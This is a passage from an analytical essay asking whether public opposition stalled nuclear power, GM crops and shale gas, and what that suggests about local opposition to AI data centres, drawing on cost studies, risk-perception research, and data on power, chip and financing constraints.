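Opposition could still have been responsible for much of the decline if it was what made reactors expensive. Eash-Gates, Klemun and colleagues (2020), in *Sources of Cost Overrun in Nuclear Power Plant Construction*, studied where the extra costs came from. They first compared 107 American plants to see whether builders had become more efficient with practice. Engineers measure this with a learning rate, the percentage by which cost falls each time total capacity doubles. If cost varies with capacity x as x⁻ᵇ, then

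learning rate = 100 × (1 − 2⁻ᵇ)

Planners usually assume a learning rate of 1% to 10% for nuclear power, meaning that the cost of a plant falls by that much with each doubling of capacity. The American rate was −115%, so each doubling multiplied the cost by 2.15. Costs rose within all four standard designs in the study, and in three of them the first plant was the cheapest, so the increase was not due to utilities repeatedly switching to more complicated reactors.

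The team then divided the cost of one common Westinghouse design into 61 categories and compared the costs in 1976 and 1987. Indirect costs, such as engineering, supervision and temporary site buildings, accounted for 72% of the increase. Pielke attributes much of this to changing safety requirements, and a 1988 government cost database listed similar reasons, including rework and constantly changing designs. But poor management also contributed. In interviews, workers said they were unproductive for 75% of their scheduled hours, often because they lacked materials or tools or because crews got in each other's way.

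The same study tried to measure the effect of safety rules directly, using the containment building, the steel and concrete shell around a reactor. The building's cost more than doubled between 1976 and 2017, and the study attributed about 30% of the rise to safety staff and inspections interfering with work on site. This doesn't settle how much regulation mattered in the 1970s, because 80% of the increase came after 1987, mostly from a new design with a much thicker steel shell. The building's direct cost was also only 3–4% of the cost of a plant.

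Costs that come from safety rules are also not necessarily the result of public opposition. Regulators would surely have tightened some rules after a reactor core melted, even if nobody had protested.

Lovering, Yip and Nordhaus compared construction costs for 349 reactors in seven countries, 58% of all reactors ever built, in *Historical construction costs of global nuclear power reactors* (2016). They found that costs rose much less in many countries than in the United States, and fell in South Korea. They concluded that nuclear technology has no inherent tendency to become more expensive.

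Pielke reports the study's figures for American reactors that were under construction when the accident happened. Their median costs were 2.8 times higher than those of reactors finished earlier, and they took 2.2 times as long to build. The accident probably doesn't explain the whole gap, since the later reactors were already facing rising costs. It also evidently didn't ruin every project. One of these reactors, St. Lucie 2 in Florida, took just six years to build and cost $3,100 per kilowatt, according to the Breakthrough Institute's summary of the study.

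Koomey, Hultman and Grubler (2016), in *A reply to "Historical construction costs of global nuclear power reactors"*, objected that the study used overnight cost, which is what a plant would cost if it were built overnight and so incurred no interest. In an invented example, two utilities each spend $4 billion on identical reactors, in equal yearly amounts, and borrow at 10%. One finishes in five years, and the other takes 12 because of lawsuits and inspections. The slower utility owes more interest, but the two reactors have the same overnight cost.

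| | Finished in 5 years | Finished in 12 years |
|---|---|---|
| Overnight cost | $4.0 billion | $4.0 billion |
| Interest during construction | $1.1 billion | $3.5 billion |
| Total | $5.1 billion | $7.5 billion |

The second reactor costs $2.4 billion more even though it contains no extra steel or concrete, and the two reactors have the same overnight cost. A study that uses overnight cost will therefore miss one of the main ways opponents can hurt a project.

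Koomey and colleagues also accused the team of choosing favourable data. South Korea's figures came from its nuclear utility, and no outsider had audited them. Koomey's group put the full cost of France's reactor programme at €106 billion, compared with the €73 billion that the team's source had used.

In *Apples and oranges* (2017), Lovering, Nordhaus and Yip replied that their critics had confused different comparisons, such as the trend in actual costs and the gap between estimated and final costs. In the American Nuclear Society's *A Conversation with Jessica Lovering*, Lovering denied picking only success stories, noting that the study also showed rising costs in the United States, Germany, Canada and Japan.

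The South Korean figures remain the weakest part of the study. Leaving them out would undermine the claim that costs can fall, but not the finding that costs rose much faster in America than elsewhere. Both sides agree that Three Mile Island raised American costs.

Pielke suggests one reason why costs differed between countries. The programmes that controlled their costs, including those in France, South Korea and China, had a central authority that could choose a design and build it repeatedly. The United States had several competing suppliers, dozens of designs, and a licensing process that gave opponents many chances to intervene.

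### Why a reactor frightens people more than a car

Nobody died in the immediate aftermath of the Three Mile Island accident, and studies have found no clear effect on the health of people living nearby. The psychologist Paul Slovic studied for years why such accidents matter so much to people. In one study, he and his colleagues asked several groups to rank 30 activities and technologies by risk. College students and members of the League of Women Voters, a civic organisation, ranked nuclear power first. Risk experts ranked it 20th and motor vehicles first.

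The two groups that ranked nuclear power first also thought it killed very few people in an ordinary year, so the public's ranking reflected something other than the average death toll.

In a 1987 article, *Perception of Risk*, Slovic reported that two broad qualities summarised most of the differences in how people rated 81 hazards. The first, "dread risk", is high when a hazard seems uncontrollable and catastrophic, or when the people in danger are not the ones who benefit. The second, "unknown risk", is high when a hazard is new and hard to observe and its harm may take years to appear. Nuclear power scored very high on both. Dread was the better predictor of how risky people thought a hazard was and how strictly they wanted the government to regulate it.

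This helps explain why a small accident can have large consequences. People learn little new about trains from a train crash, but they may see an accident with a dreaded and poorly understood technology as a warning that the experts have lost control. Slovic used Three Mile Island as his main example.

Advanced AI has several of the same qualities, since it is new, hard to observe and largely outside the control of the people it affects. Opponents of data centres, however, mostly mention familiar worries about electricity bills, water and local life. Slovic's work may therefore be a better guide to how people would react to a serious AI accident than to why they oppose data centres now.

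Fear of nuclear power was common even where the industry thrived, so fear alone doesn't explain why its growth ended elsewhere. In the 1990s, Slovic and his colleagues surveyed people in France and the United States and found that both publics considered nuclear power very risky. The French trusted the experts and officials in charge more than Americans did, and were more likely to think their country needed the electricity.

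### Similar movements, different results

Anti-nuclear movements grew in France, Sweden, the United States and West Germany in the 1970s, but had very different effects. The political scientist Herbert Kitschelt compared them in *Political Opportunity Structures and Political Protest* (1986) and argued that their effects depended on how open each state was to new demands and how well it could carry out its policies.

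| | Strong ability to carry out policy | Weak ability to carry out policy |
|---|---|---|
| **Open to new demands** | Sweden | United States |
| **Closed to new demands** | France | West Germany |

Swedish parties took up the issue of nuclear power early. It helped bring down a government in 1978, and the country held a referendum in 1980. Parliament then decided to allow 12 reactors in total and to close them all by 2010.

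French protesters had little effect on national policy. Parliament had hardly any say over the programme, one state-owned company built the reactors, and the courts seldom interfered. A protester died at a 1977 demonstration against a reactor at Creys-Malville, but construction continued. France eventually got more than two-thirds of its electricity from nuclear power.

Opponents in the United States and West Germany were able to delay individual plants but could not get the national government to abandon nuclear power. Americans used licensing hearings, lawsuits and state politics. West Germans found officials less willing to listen, so they occupied building sites, most famously at Wyhl in 1975, and also went to court. Kitschelt described the result in both countries as a stalemate, in which delays and higher costs obstructed a policy that each government still officially supported.

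The comparison covers only four countries, so other differences between them could explain the results. France, for example, had little coal or gas of its own, which gave it more reason to persist with nuclear power. Kolb's *Explaining the Political Outcomes of Social Movements* examined 18 wealthy countries in the years before Chernobyl. It also found that political institutions mattered, as did public opinion and disagreements among the elite, but that the importance of each depended on what the movement wanted.

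Sweden also shows that an official decision may not last. Parliament abandoned the 2010 deadline, and six of the 12 reactors still operate. Kitschelt was describing the movements' immediate effects, some of which faded, while other effects took decades to appear.

The American pattern resembles the current dispute over data centres, in which the federal government favours construction but local opponents can still hold up individual projects.

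### Chernobyl and the competitors of nuclear power

The much worse accident at Chernobyl, in Soviet Ukraine, happened in April 1986. Favourable opinion of nuclear power in Finland then fell from 35% to 22%. *The Political Economic Determinants of Nuclear Power* (Makarin, Qian and Wang, 2024) tested whether the fossil fuel industry used public fear after the accident to turn governments against nuclear power, a competitor.

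They linked US campaign donations from 1979 to 2014 with votes in Congress on nuclear bills. In the election cycle after Chernobyl, donations from fossil fuel companies rose by about 40% compared with those from other firms. Members of Congress who received more of this money became more likely to vote against nuclear power, especially in close votes. Newspapers that had carried more fossil fuel advertising before the accident published more anti-nuclear articles after it, although the companies did not buy more advertisements.

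In Britain, mining unions sponsored some Labour MPs, and the Conservative government saw nuclear power as a way to depend less on the miners. After Chernobyl, the MPs sponsored by mining unions gave many more anti-nuclear speeches than their colleagues. MPs sponsored by other unions showed no such change, and the mining unions' MPs showed no similar change in their speeches about hospitals or health. This makes it less likely that they had simply become more worried about safety.

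The study is good evidence that organised competitors can use public fear, much as taxi drivers have done in New York's dispute over robotaxis. It is weaker evidence that they slowed nuclear construction. Donations and votes may be correlated because companies give to politicians who already agree with them. The British evidence consists of speeches, since parliament seldom voted on nuclear power.

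Makarin and colleagues also estimate that Chernobyl left the world with 389 fewer nuclear plants, which seems much too high. They counted operating reactors in 34 countries and found that each country added an average of 0.3 fewer a year after 1986. Multiplying this by 34 countries and 38 years gives 389. But the calculation counts everything that changed after 1986 as an effect of the accident, including the effects of a collapse in oil prices that year. It also includes 173 missing plants in the United States, where utilities had ordered no new plants since 1978.

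*The Political Economic Effect of Chernobyl on Nuclear Energy Investment* (Qian, 2023), an earlier version of the research, attributes the slowdown to longer construction delays in democracies. That explanation is easier to believe because delays affect reactors that utilities have already ordered.

### Austria and Germany

Austria is the clearest case of voters stopping nuclear power. Its first nuclear plant, at Zwentendorf, was ready to start when the country held a referendum on 5 November 1978. Opponents won with 50.5% of the vote, a margin of about 30,000. Parliament banned nuclear power the following month, and the plant has never operated.

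Neither cost nor an accident can explain this result, because the builders had already spent the money and Three Mile Island was still four months away. But Chancellor Bruno Kreisky had hinted that he might resign if he lost, which gave his opponents a reason to vote no that was unrelated to nuclear power. The margin was so small that those votes may have decided the outcome. Austria later built a coal-fired power station nearby.

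The German movement took much longer to succeed. A closed political system gave activists a reason to found their own party, the Greens, which entered the national government in 1998. Two years later, that government agreed with the utilities to limit the lives of existing reactors. Angela Merkel's government extended those limits in 2010, then reversed the decision a few months later, after the Fukushima accident. It closed eight of the country's 17 reactors in 2011, and the last three shut in April 2023.

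Fukushima made nuclear power a much greater political risk in Germany, although the risk of a tsunami there had not changed. Merkel's party faced an important state election two weeks after the accident and lost it to a coalition led by the Greens. By then Germany had not opened a new reactor for more than 20 years, so the phase-out closed existing plants long after growth had stopped.

Jarvis, Deschênes and Jha estimated the cost of the closures by using hourly data and a machine-learning model to work out which power stations would have run if the reactors had stayed open. They found that coal plants and imports had mostly replaced the lost nuclear power. Makarin and colleagues report that the cost to society was between €3 billion and €8 billion a year, mostly from deaths caused by air pollution. The figure depends on the methods and on the monetary value assigned to an early death. A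 2019 draft of Jarvis, Deschênes and Jha's paper had put it at about $12 billion.

People who feared a nuclear accident became safer from one, but other people breathed dirtier air. Refusing a technology can shift harm to people who had no part in the decision, and the refusal may still seem successful because the new harm is much less visible.

### Delay, cost and the return of support

Outside the few countries that banned or closed reactors, opponents hurt nuclear power mainly by delaying plants. The Three Mile Island accident gave opponents of the Shoreham plant on Long Island, New York, for example, a new way to do this, because federal regulators then began to require evacuation plans for the area around each reactor. In 1983, Suffolk County decided that no plan could work and refused to take part in planning. The plant still received its full licence in April 1989, but it shut two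 months later and never restarted. Its owner sold the plant, which had cost about $5.5 billion, to the state for one dollar.

Benson found a broader sign of the same effect in *The Subnational Political Economy of Power Plants* (2020). Nuclear plants cost more to build in states with more environmentalist politics, but coal plants did not, which suggests that those states were not simply expensive places to build. Many environmentalists at the time opposed nuclear power, and some openly preferred coal. Benson calls the evidence suggestive, since nuclear plants may also have been more sensitive to other differences between states.

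Delay hurts most when a project is already close to losing money. American opponents in the late 1970s faced utilities with spare capacity and very expensive loans, so a few more years of hearings could end a nuclear project. Similar protests might have achieved much less in 1967, when demand was growing at 7% a year. Data centre developers are now more like the utilities of 1967, with customers waiting for almost everything they can build. If demand for AI weakened, the same amount of local opposition could stop many more projects.

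Public support for nuclear power has since recovered. In the United States it fell from 62% in 2010 to 44% in 2016, according to Gallup figures that Makarin and colleagues cite, but was back to 61% by 2025. In March 2026, the president of the European Commission, Ursula von der Leyen, called Europe's retreat from nuclear power a "strategic mistake" (The Loop's *Nuclear legitimacy is back, but geopolitical fragmentation limits deployment*). Concern about climate change helped, as did wars that disrupted gas and oil supplies. Lovering warns in *When Power Becomes a Liability* that political interference with the American safety regulator could turn people against nuclear power again.

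Construction has recovered much more slowly than opinion. The only two reactors the United States has both started and finished this century, at the Vogtle plant in Georgia, cost about $35 billion. Pielke cites a government review that blamed faulty components, late deliveries, an incomplete design and a workforce that had lost its experience during 30 years without new projects. The second reactor cost less to build than the first.

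## Did bans on genetically modified crops and shale gas stop them or move them elsewhere?

Genetically modified (GM) crops and shale gas are useful comparisons for AI because some democracies refused them while similar countries, or even neighbouring states, went ahead. The European Union has kept GM crops off nearly all its farmland for more than 25 years. France, New York and England stopped the drilling method that shale gas depends on. World output of both grew anyway. Bans on production seem to have reduced it very little, though buyers who refused a product sometimes had a much larger effect.

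### Europe's halt on GM crops

A GM crop has genes that scientists have added or altered, usually so that the plant survives weedkiller or poisons the insects that eat it. American farmers began planting GM crops widely in 1996. GM varieties covered 17% of US soybean land in 1997, 68% in 2001 and 96% in 2025, according to UkrAgroConsult's *GE seed use in US sees uptick*.

Murphy and Levidow recount that Europe's big supermarket chains responded to protests in the late 1990s by taking GM ingredients out of the food they sold under their own names. From 1999, EU politicians informally held back approval of new GM products until stricter laws had restored public confidence. The United States, Canada and Argentina, which all exported GM crops, took the dispute to the World Trade Organization (WTO) in 2003. According to USTR's *Measures Affecting the Approval and Marketing of Biotech Products*,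 a WTO panel found on 29 September 2006 that Europe had applied a general moratorium in practice from June 1999 to August 2003.

The ruling changed little on European farms. The panel objected to the delay but did not decide whether GM food was safe, and Europe had already resumed approving GM imports in 2004. The panel also could not order supermarkets to stock them. In 2015 the EU allowed member states to ban a GM crop on their own land even after the EU had approved it. By about 2020, bans covered all or part of nineteen countries, according to US Department of Agriculture text reposted in Genetic Literacy Project's *USDA* (2021).

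| Hectares of GM crops | European Union | United States | World |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2000 | About 26,000 | 30 million | 44 million |
| 2016 | About 136,000 | 73 million | 185 million |
| 2024 | 70,317 | 75 million | 210 million |

The European figure for 2024 comes from Anses, the French food safety agency, and the other two from Seed World's *Adoption Record* (2025). ISAAA (2026), which promotes these crops, gives a somewhat different American area of 79.9 million hectares. On either figure, the United States plants more than a thousand times as many hectares of GM crops as the EU. The world total reached a record 216 million hectares in 2025, and China's area grew by 79% in a year, according to AgriBusiness Global's *AgbioInvestor Updates GM Monitor with 2025 Global GM Crop Data*.

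Europe's refusal may have kept GM varieties off roughly 9 million hectares of maize land, equal to 4% of the world's current GM crop area. EU farmers planted 102,000 hectares of GM maize around 2020, about 1% of the EU's maize land, so the EU had around 10 million hectares of maize in all. The estimate assumes that GM varieties would have covered nine-tenths of that land, as they do in the United States. GM rapeseed and sugar beet would have added more.

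Bans don't fully explain why EU farmers plant so few GM crops. Guerrero (2025), in *Biotechnology and Other New Production Technologies Annual*, lists nine member states that did not opt out, but only Spain and Portugal grow GM crops. The only variety the EU allows farmers to grow, MON810 maize, protects against the corn borer. That protection is valuable in Spain's Ebro valley, where the insect is endemic, but gives a Finnish farmer little reason to buy the seed. Even in Spain, water shortages and more profitable tree crops limit how much maize farmers plant.

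The refusal itself partly explains the lack of other approved varieties, since companies have little reason to develop crops for a market they may never enter. Guerrero found very few requests for field trials in Spain and attributes this to uncertainty about whether the resulting crops could be sold. Some of the research also left Europe. In 2012 the German chemical company BASF moved the headquarters of its plant biotechnology business to North Carolina.

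### Why Europeans refused

In March 1996 the British government admitted that bovine spongiform encephalopathy (BSE), a fatal cattle disease, had probably spread to people who ate beef. For years it had assured the public that beef was safe. American GM soya began arriving in Europe that autumn, unlabelled and mixed with ordinary soya.

Gaskell (2000), in *Agricultural Biotechnology and Public Attitudes in the European Union*, reports a 1999 survey of 16,082 people. Europeans supported genetic tests and GM medicines but opposed GM food, so they were not hostile to biotechnology in general. Gaskell suggests that BSE and other food scares had made people more sensitive about what they ate, and that without labels they could not choose whether to eat GM food.

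The survey's best-known result is that opposition to GM food rose from 39% in 1996 to 53% in 1999. Those percentages cover only the "decided public", people whose answers fitted one of three common patterns. Among everyone surveyed, consistent opponents rose from 20% to 24%, while supporters fell from 32% to 21%.

A supermarket has reason to drop an ingredient long before most of its customers object to it. GM ingredients saved retailers very little money, because most of the gains went to farmers and seed companies. But a chain that kept them could lose worried shoppers to one that didn't. Marks & Spencer dropped them in March 1999, and Sainsbury, Safeway and Tesco followed, according to *Exploring the GMO narrative through labeling*. Gaskell found that these decisions then confirmed people's fears. One focus group reaction was "We've been eating these unsafe things for years and nobody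 told us."

Experts mostly thought that the public had misjudged the risks. In *GM foods and the misperception of risk perception*, Gaskell, Allum and colleagues (2004) argue that a lack of benefits mattered more. They grouped 4,524 respondents by whether each agreed that GM food would benefit many people and whether each thought it posed risks to future generations.

| Group | Share of respondents | Share of the group wanting to encourage GM food |
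|---|---|---|
| Benefits and no risks | 14% | 81% |
| Benefits and risks | 18% | 52% |
| Neither | 6% | 27% |
| Risks and no benefits | 62% | 17% |

Among people who saw risks, those who also saw benefits were three times as likely to want GM food encouraged. Predicted support fell by about 0.7 points between the lowest and highest levels of perceived risk among people who strongly agreed that GM food had benefits, but by only 0.3 among those who saw none. The researchers conclude that reassurance about safety was largely irrelevant to most opponents, who saw no reason to take even a small risk. They point to mobile phones, which spread quickly despite widely publicized health fears because people found them useful.

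The survey cannot show which belief came first, and someone who already disliked GM food may have denied that it had benefits for that reason. But British shoppers' behaviour fits the researchers' explanation. From 1996, Sainsbury and Safeway sold a clearly labelled genetically modified tomato purée that was cheaper than the ordinary kind. It sold well until the wider controversy led the supermarkets to withdraw it.

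Perceived usefulness may also explain part of the gap with the United States, where 69% of people called GM food useful, compared with 46% in Europe. *Seeds, food and trade wars*, however, calls the link between public opinion and the WTO case tenuous and points to interest groups on both sides. National policies did not closely follow opinion either. In 1999 the Dutch were the least opposed to GM food in the EU, at 25% of the decided public, but their government later opted out of growing GM crops, while Sweden, with 59% opposed, did not opt out.

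The BSE scandal helped to start Europeans' refusal of GM food. *Europeans and Biotechnology in 2010* (Gaskell, Stares and colleagues, 2010) found that the crisis of confidence from the BSE years had faded by 2010, but views of GM food were still entrenched.

### Imported feed and the wheat nobody sold

European livestock went on eating GM crops from abroad. The EU requires a label on food when more than 0.9% of an ingredient is genetically modified, but not on meat, milk or eggs from animals that ate GM feed. Shoppers can therefore avoid GM ingredients much more easily than meat from animals raised on GM soya. Guerrero writes that most food manufacturers in Spain have removed GM ingredients to avoid the label, while livestock farmers there rely on soya from the United States, Brazil and Argentina.

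The EU imports roughly 30 million tonnes of soybeans and soybean meal a year, most of it from GM crops. At about 3 tonnes a hectare, that takes around 10 million hectares abroad, more than a hundred times the EU's own GM area. Europe already imported most of its soya before GM varieties existed, because the crop grows better in the Americas, so not all of this is displacement.

Wheat turned out very differently because people eat it directly and importers could refuse it. The United States had not banned GM wheat, but in 2004 the American company Monsanto shelved a weedkiller-resistant variety after American and Canadian farmers warned that customers in Europe and Japan might stop buying from them. Argentina approved a drought-tolerant GM wheat in 2020 but delayed full commercial sale until Brazil, its main customer, agreed to accept it.

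Refusal in a large market may also influence other governments. In the WTO case, the United States argued that Europe's halt had contributed to restrictions in some developing countries, according to UNCTAD, the UN's trade and development body. The United States had an interest in blaming Europe, but governments that hoped to export food to Europe did have a reason to keep GM crops out. The effect has since weakened. ISAAA's *Developing Nations Drive Global GM Crop Growth* (2026) reports that developing countries have planted more GM crops than industrialised ones every year since 2012 and had 57% of the world's GM crop area in 2024.

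### Europe's new law on gene editing

The EU is loosening its rules for plants made with some newer genetic techniques. According to the European Commission, Regulation 2026/1388 covers plants made by targeted mutagenesis, which changes a plant's DNA at a chosen place, or cisgenesis, which adds genes from the same species or one it can breed with. Parliament gave final approval on 17 June 2026, and the law entered into force on 16 July. Most of it will apply only from 17 July 2028, and these plants remain under the GM rules until then.

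The law distinguishes category 1 plants, which conventional breeding could also have produced, from category 2 plants, whose changes are more extensive. Plants that officials have verified as category 1 are exempt from most of the old requirements. Category 2 plants still need authorisation, and member states can ban farmers from growing them, according to ISAAA's *European Parliament Approves New Rules for Genomic Techniques in Agriculture*. Organic farmers cannot use either kind. Crops with genes from unrelated species, like MON810, stay under the old system.

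Europe still refuses the original GM crops, but about 30 years after the controversy began, it exempted a group of newer techniques.

### Shale gas in France, New York and England

Shale gas is natural gas trapped in rock so dense that the gas won't flow into an ordinary well. Companies drill sideways through the rock, then crack it by pumping in water, sand and chemicals at high pressure. The method, called fracking, transformed American gas production after about 2008.

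France's parliament banned fracking in July 2011, before commercial shale production had begun there. New York State stopped issuing permits for large-scale fracking in 2008 while it reviewed the environmental effects, and in December 2014 Governor Andrew Cuomo's administration announced a ban, citing health risks. England imposed a ban in November 2019. Liz Truss's government lifted it in September 2022, but her successor restored it within weeks.

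The rounded figures below are from American government statistics, in trillions of cubic feet of gas.

| Production | 2010 | 2014 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| New York | 0.04 | 0.02 | 0.01 |
| Pennsylvania | 0.6 | 4.3 | 7.6 |
| Texas | 6.7 | 8.0 | 12 |
| United States | 22 | 27 | 41 |

National gas production nearly doubled in 13 years, and Pennsylvania supplied more than a third of the increase. Much of Pennsylvania's drilling would have happened without New York's ban, so its growth was not simply drilling that moved across the state line. The Marcellus shale lies under both states, but it generally becomes thinner and shallower towards the north, which makes it less productive. The New York counties along the border looked promising but probably could not have matched the best parts of Pennsylvania.

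If New York had produced a tenth as much gas as Pennsylvania in 2023, it would have added about 0.8 trillion cubic feet, or 2% of the national total. Even that overstates the loss, because in the mid-2010s northeastern Pennsylvania often had more gas than its pipelines could carry. Producers there sold it at a discount, and wells in New York would have competed for some of the same customers.

New York's opposition to pipelines may have held back gas production more than its drilling ban did. In 2016 the state refused a water permit for the Constitution pipeline, which would have carried Pennsylvania's gas across New York. The developer abandoned the project in 2020, then tried to revive it in 2025. New Yorkers still use more than a trillion cubic feet of gas a year, nearly all of it from outside the state.

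France is harder to judge because nobody drilled enough to find out how much gas it could produce. In 2013 the US Energy Information Administration estimated that the country had 137 trillion cubic feet of recoverable shale gas. Its estimates for Poland were even larger, and Poland's government wanted the industry. Companies drilled about 70 wells there but found the rock disappointing. ExxonMobil left in 2012, and Chevron and ConocoPhillips left in 2015. Poland never produced shale gas commercially. French shale might have been better, but Poland's experience shows that public consent would not have been enough.

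England's halt was partly a safety measure. Fracking in Lancashire caused a magnitude 2.9 tremor in August 2019, and the regulator concluded that it could not predict how large such tremors would be. Fracking was also unpopular, and the government was about to fight an election. Companies had fracked only a handful of English shale wells by then, so no one can say with much confidence how much gas the country gave up.

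Landowners also had more to gain in the United States, where they often own the gas under their land and collect royalties when a company extracts it. In Britain and France the state generally controls these rights, so people living near a well could expect lorries and noise but little of the income. Royalties probably made consent easier to get in Pennsylvania, although they did not satisfy everyone. Voters in Denton, Texas, banned fracking in their city in November 2014, and the state legislature overrode them about six months later.

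France has banned fracking but continues to buy gas that American companies produce that way. In 2020 the French energy company Engie, which is partly owned by the state, abandoned talks with an American company on a large contract for liquefied gas after the government raised concerns about emissions. In 2022, as Russian supplies fell, Engie signed a 15-year contract with the same company.

### How often a project meets opposition

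Famous disputes are a poor guide to how often people refuse a technology, because projects that meet no opposition rarely make the news. To avoid this problem, Stokes, Franzblau and colleagues (2023), in *Prevalence and predictors of wind energy opposition in North America*, started from lists of wind projects instead of lists of protests. They searched almost 36,000 news articles for lawsuits, protests, restrictive laws or hostile letters to the editor aimed at each project.

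The study found significant opposition to 197 of 1,184 American projects (17%) and 41 of 231 Canadian projects (18%) between 2000 and 2016. From the first half of the period to the second, the rate rose from 13% to 19% in the United States and from 8% to 21% in Canada. Opposition was concentrated in a few regions, affecting 31% of projects in the American Northeast and 37% in Ontario.

Opponents tended to fight larger projects, so the share of generating capacity that met opposition was higher than the share of projects. Opposed American projects averaged 110 megawatts and the others 70, and opposition affected about 24% of the capacity in the sample. The protests were often small, with a median of 23 protesters in the United States and 34 in Canada where articles gave a number.

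These rates are probably too low. The American data over-represent projects close to completion, so they miss some that opponents stopped early. Stokes and colleagues found 25 more opposed projects in another list, all but one of them cancelled. Adding them would raise the American rate only to about 18%, but nobody knows how many others are missing. The search also required at least three articles before counting a project as opposed, which would exclude disputes that got little coverage.

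Projects can also go ahead despite opposition, and the study does not give the share that opponents stopped. Data Center Watch counted 66% of protested data centre projects as blocked or delayed in spring 2025. If data centres met opposition as often as wind farms did, those blocked or delayed projects would be only 11% of all projects. The true share may well be higher, since data centres are far less popular than wind power.

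### When refusal stops a technology and when it moves

Several conditions seem to explain why some refusals had a much larger effect than others. One is whether people can import the product. Europe can buy soya from Brazil, and New York can buy gas from Pennsylvania, so banning production need not reduce consumption. Another is whether producers have other sites that are nearly as good. A gas company refused permission in New York could drill in Pennsylvania, but Austria could not move its finished reactor at Zwentendorf.

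Economists have a simple way to estimate how much production moves when one place bans a widely traded product. The ban makes the product scarcer, which raises its price. Other producers then supply more, and buyers use less. Suppose a 1% rise in price leads other producers to supply *s*% more and buyers to use *d*% less. If the banned output is small compared with the whole market, then

share of lost output replaced elsewhere = s / (s + d)

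If *s* is 1 and *d* is 0.25, producers elsewhere replace 80% of what the ban prevented. A ban that prevents 10 units of production therefore reduces the world total by only 2 units. If other producers can hardly expand, so that *s* is 0.1, they replace 29%, and the world total falls by about 7 units.

When buyers refuse a product, by contrast, its price falls. If they give up 10 units in the first example, other customers use 2 units more, so world output falls by 8 units instead of 2. It therefore matters a great deal whether buyers can recognise a product and refuse it. GM wheat needed acceptance from millers and foreign importers, but European farms could use GM feed without the meat being labelled.

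When another large jurisdiction bans production, there are fewer places where it can expand, and each new import restriction reduces the number of customers. Europe's ban on growing GM crops had little effect on the world total because the United States, Brazil and Argentina kept planting them. Monsanto's GM wheat, by contrast, faced likely resistance from several major importers at once.

| Case | Could people import it? | Were other sites available? | Could buyers easily refuse it? | Did other large places refuse? | Result |
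|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GM animal feed in Europe | Yes | Yes | No | No | World output kept growing |
| Monsanto's GM wheat | Yes | Yes | Yes | Likely, as importers | The company shelved it |
| Shale gas in New York | Yes | Yes | No | No | Growth happened in other states |
| Shale gas in France | Yes | Yes, abroad | Only partly | Some, in Europe | Imports continued; the lost output is unknown |

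AI products differ in the same ways. Nobody can import a robotaxi ride, so New York City's refusal to allow robotaxis leaves its residents without them. But a chatbot's answers can come from a distant data centre, so residents who block a data centre nearby can keep using AI while the developer looks for land in another state or country. If the supply of chips is the main limit on computing power, the chips meant for the blocked site can go to another, and total computing power may hardly change.

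## Is consent a tighter limit than power, chips, money or safety rules?

Blocking a data centre reduces the total supply of computing power only if permission is scarcer than everything else the project needs. At the end of 2026, permission is the scarcest input in some American counties but probably not in the United States as a whole, where shortages of electrical equipment and affordable loans seem to be holding back more construction. This could change around 2028, because Texas and Ohio have just elected governors who campaigned for pauses, and developers have asked to connect hundreds of gigawatts of data centres in Texas alone.

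### Power and electrical equipment

*Stop Saying Half of 2026 US Datacenter Capacity Is Canceled*, a SemiAnalysis article (Knuhtsen, Barkin and Eliahou Ontiveros, 2026), reports that a new grid connection takes seven to ten years in several metropolitan areas. Developers also wait more than a year for most essential electrical equipment. One small transformer part takes three to five years to arrive, and the transformer cannot ship without it. New factories will help only slowly. Hitachi Energy announced one in September 2025 and does not expect to open it until 2028.

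Buyers' behaviour suggests that this shortage is severe. Companies ordering their own generating equipment commonly pay 10–15% in advance to keep a place in the queue. Vertiv and Schneider, which make electrical equipment for data centres, earn margins above 20%. Other firms make large profits by selling or leasing land that already has a grid connection. The price of that land might also show how much developers value permission, but a connected site may have its local approvals as well, so it is hard to separate the value of permission from the value of the connection.

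Many developers plan to avoid the grid or rely on it less. Patrizio (2026) reports in *Up to 50% of data center capacity slated for 2026* that projects generating some or all of their own power make up fewer than 10% of announced sites but nearly half of announced capacity. Much of this capacity has not been built. According to Latitude Media (2026), only 3% of the large data centres due to open in 2026 planned to rely entirely on their own power.

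Developers who secured power before the shortage worsened are doing better than the rest. The research firm Sightline Climate told Axios in February that developers with early contracts for power and equipment were opening sites quickly.

### Chips, memory and the contrast with China

The main shortage may soon move from power to chips. *Datacenters 2027* (Eliahou Ontiveros, Knuhtsen and Patel, October 2026) forecasts that the world will add 50 gigawatts of data centres in 2027, about as much as it had built in total up to 2024, and that memory and processor chips could then become the tightest limit. If so, winning more zoning votes would add very little computing power, because companies would have no chips to put in the extra buildings.

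China already seems to be in this position. In November 2026 the research group Epoch AI published *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap*. It estimated that Huawei's site at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, had about 7% of the computing capacity of the world's largest data centre, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. China has plenty of energy, but Huawei makes far fewer chips than its American rival Nvidia, and Huawei's best chips use more electricity for the same work.

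Chinese AI companies have also rented Nvidia chips in other countries' data centres, which they would have much less reason to do if they were short of land or willing neighbours at home rather than chips. If chips are that scarce, residents could block many sites without reducing the total built, so public consent does not currently limit construction in China.

American export controls, imposed for security reasons, are one cause of China's chip shortage. They are the clearest case of regulation holding back a country's AI, and neither Chinese voters nor Chinese safety officials chose them.

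### Money and customers

Companies worldwide issued $113 billion of AI-related debt in June 2026 but only $23 billion in September, according to Parekh (2026), in *AI*. By October, the yield on one bond from CoreWeave, which rents out computing power, had risen above 15%. Hausmann and colleagues used the same kind of evidence, very high interest rates, to conclude that a shortage of savings was limiting Brazil's growth.

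The largest technology companies have mostly escaped this squeeze. The research firm TrendForce expected nine big American and Chinese cloud providers to invest $957 billion in 2026, 106% more than in 2025, and over $1.5 trillion in 2027, according to EconoTimes' *Cloud Providers’ 2027 Capital Spending May Exceed $1.5 Trillion* (2026). They can pay for much of this from their existing businesses, while CoreWeave and similar companies, known as neoclouds, depend on lenders.

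The firms that least need to borrow are doing best, but that doesn't show that money is the limit. Those firms also have experienced local lawyers and spare sites, so they would probably do best if consent were the limit too.

Lenders have reasons to worry that are unrelated to public opposition. CoreWeave leases data centres for 15 years or more but rents out the computing power for shorter periods, so it could lose its customers and still owe rent. Opposition may still raise borrowing costs, because a lender who expects years of hearings will want a higher return. Parekh relays a Financial Times report that blamed a combination of project delays, public backlash and shaky investor confidence.

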